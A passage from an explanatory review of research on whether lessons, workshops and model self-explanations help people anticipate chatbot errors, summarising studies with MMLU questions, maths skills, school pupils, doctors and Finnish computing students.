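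The second test used GPT-3.5 and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers many school and professional subjects. The lessons made no difference to people who had GPT-3.5's help, who scored 75.0% without the lessons and 74.4% with them. GPT-3.5 alone scored 72.9%, and people alone scored 52.8%. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the lessons added little because the model was so much better than the people, and because its short explanations often included a statement that it could not answer. Everyone, including those who did not take the lessons, had also seen a summary of the model's accuracy.

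The combined accuracy of a person and a model is also an imprecise measure of whether the person can spot errors. Suppose someone rejects a wrong answer to a four-option question but doesn't know the right one. A guess among the other three will be right a third of the time, so catching ten errors this way adds only about three right answers.

### Finding failures worth teaching

Stringham and colleagues wanted to know which stage caused the disappointing result. They first checked whether models' errors formed groups large enough to be worth teaching. One test used 4,900 school maths problems, sorted into 49 skills such as adding fractions with different denominators. They treated a skill as worth a warning if the model got at least one in three of the problems wrong (an error ratio of at least 0.5).

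Five skills met this threshold for GPT-3.5 and covered 37.6% of its errors, but only one did for GPT-4o, and it covered 11.2%. A GPT-4o user would have had only one rule to remember, but almost nine in ten errors would have fallen outside it. The researchers also excluded a skill with 0% accuracy so that it would not skew the analysis, although if that figure was right, this was the failure users most needed to know about.

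So there were groups of errors, but programs did not always describe them well. Stringham and colleagues had another model rate how closely each program's descriptions matched the known weak skills, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). When GPT-4o was given the wrongly answered questions and asked what they had in common, its descriptions averaged between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and subject. The method from 2023 never averaged above 3.25. One description of a weakness in multiplying and dividing fractions stressed adding and subtracting them, which would have led learners to check the wrong problems.

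### Learning the list

For the last stage, Stringham and colleagues reused the GPT-3.5 questions and descriptions from the 2023 study, but this time asked participants whether they would use the AI for each question, would not use it, or were uncertain. A pilot with paid online workers had produced too many careless or confused answers, so the researchers recruited 20 people from their own network, mainly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Each person judged 20 questions, took the lesson, and judged the same 20 again.

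Scores rose for 18 of the 20 people (p = 0.0009), and the average gain was large, at 0.88 standard deviations. On this measure, the lesson that had not improved joint accuracy did help people anticipate the model's failures. But the results varied greatly by subject:

| Type of question | Correct before the lesson | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
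| Matches none of the rules | 0% | 63% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Participants seem to have applied some rules too broadly. No rule mentioned moral scenarios, but one described GPT-3.5 as good at questions related to sociology. Participants predicted failure on moral scenarios 16 times before the lesson and only three times after it. They may also have applied a warning about calculations to questions on machine learning.

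The third row of the table also inflates the overall gain. Five of the 20 questions matched none of the rules, and the right response was "uncertain". Recognising that no rule applies is useful, but it isn't the same as predicting an error. A 63-point gain on a quarter of the questions adds about 16 points to the overall score. The average gain was 20 points for people without graduate training in computer science and 11 points for those with it, so these five questions probably account for most of it. The study also had no comparison group that judged the questions twice without a lesson. It shows that people can learn a list, but it is weaker evidence that they became better at predicting errors.

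### Lessons in the classroom

School lessons usually combine examples of failures with an account of how chatbots work. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a short text of this kind on 36 Estonian students in their final year of school. Nineteen read about next-token prediction, ChatGPT's limitations and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its errors. The other 17 read only a general introduction. In October 2024, all 36 worked on eight maths puzzles with answers from GPT-4o, half of which were wrong.

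| What students read | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| General introduction | 81% | 56% | 25 points |
| Full lesson | 63% | 49% | 14 points |

The full lesson made students reject more right answers (p = 0.025). They also accepted fewer wrong ones, but that difference could be due to chance. They became more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit. They felt better informed about how ChatGPT works, but not significantly better informed about its limitations.

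In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tried a two-hour workshop with pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The workshop explained how language models work and fail, then had pupils practise judging a prompt, checking the answer and asking again. Two days later, 116 pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot; 76 of them had attended the workshop and 40 had not. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

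Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the others. After accepting one, they asked follow-up questions 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their own final answers scored slightly higher (11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3; p = 0.040).

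This is encouraging, but the school assigned whole classes to the two groups according to their timetables, so the groups may have differed from the start. The workshop also combined explanation with practice, so it's unclear which helped. Above all, the pupils learned to deal with incomplete questions, which lead to the kind of error the intern metaphor already predicts. This skill doesn't help when a chatbot gets a complete question wrong.

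Much longer training may still leave people vulnerable. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, whose advice to some of them contained planted errors. Those doctors scored significantly lower than the ones whose advice was error-free. Since all 44 had taken the course, the trial doesn't show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse.

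### Explaining errors and predicting them

In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, Pope and Tedre (2026) had first-year computing students at a Finnish university train small language models in a web browser. The students chose a text, such as the works of Shakespeare, and watched the model's output change from random characters to more coherent text. Before and after the exercise, 162 students explained in writing why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text.

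Misconceptions, such as the idea that the model had mistranslated from English into Finnish, fell from 37 mentions to 10. The share of students who blamed the training data rose from 13% to 38%. These are better explanations, but they may not lead to better predictions. Students can blame almost any error on inadequate training data after the fact, and Pope and Tedre did not ask them to predict which questions a model would get wrong. The study also had no comparison group. Students often wrote that the data set was too small or the training too short, which probably applied better to their own tiny models than to a commercial chatbot. One of the supposed misconceptions, that the model had searched the web badly, can now be the correct explanation, because many chatbots search the web.

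*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps people predict its other answers. The study's 28 participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a related question. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

The explanations raised the accuracy of people's predictions only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The accuracy gain amounts to about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which chance could easily explain.

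Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the next question. One participant read that a national programme provides free or cheap school lunches, and used this to work out GPT-4's answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. After reading a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, one participant wrongly predicted GPT-4's answer to a question about police officers.

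To predict an error, a user must also know whether the answer they expect from the model would be right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones.

### Lists against metaphors

A list's main weakness is that it goes out of date. The one skill that stood out for GPT-4o may be no problem for a model released in 2026, so someone has to test each new model and rewrite the list. Products built on the same model may also need different lists.

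Lists also become harder to compile as models improve. Suppose researchers test a model on 1,000 problems, 20 for each of 50 skills. If it gets 30% wrong, they have an average of six errors per skill and can start to see which skills stand out. If it gets 3% wrong, they have only 30 errors, fewer than one per skill. They would need ten times as many problems to collect as many errors, and perhaps no skill would reach an error ratio of 0.5. A lower threshold would put more skills on the list, but users would then have to check more right answers for each error they found. Users of better models also need these lists more because, according to Ibrahim and colleagues, wrong answers look more convincing as models improve, which makes errors harder to notice.

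A metaphor needs no test results to predict how a model will do on tasks nobody has tried. That prediction may be wrong, as it was when people who thought of models as autocomplete expected them to keep failing at simple sums. People can also generalize wrongly from a list of failures, as the participants did with moral scenarios. But a teacher can correct one entry on a list and leave the rest alone, whereas learning that one of a metaphor's predictions has failed doesn't tell the user which others to drop.

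Practice lets people learn with the current model on their own work, but it teaches them to predict errors only if they find out which answers were wrong, as they did in the traffic-light lessons. Someone who asks a chatbot for a fact and never checks it doesn't get that feedback. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations, found that users recover from errors in different ways and with different results, so practice alone is unlikely to teach everyone the same lessons.

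A list of specific failures can cover more tasks if it explains why each failure happens. For example, a warning that a chatbot miscounts letters covers only one task. Adding that the chatbot receives text as tokens, and so may not have access to individual letters, also gives users a reason to check word lengths and anagrams, but no reason to distrust an answer about history. Users can apply this kind of explanation to new tasks, as they can a metaphor, but they have a better idea of which tasks it applies to.
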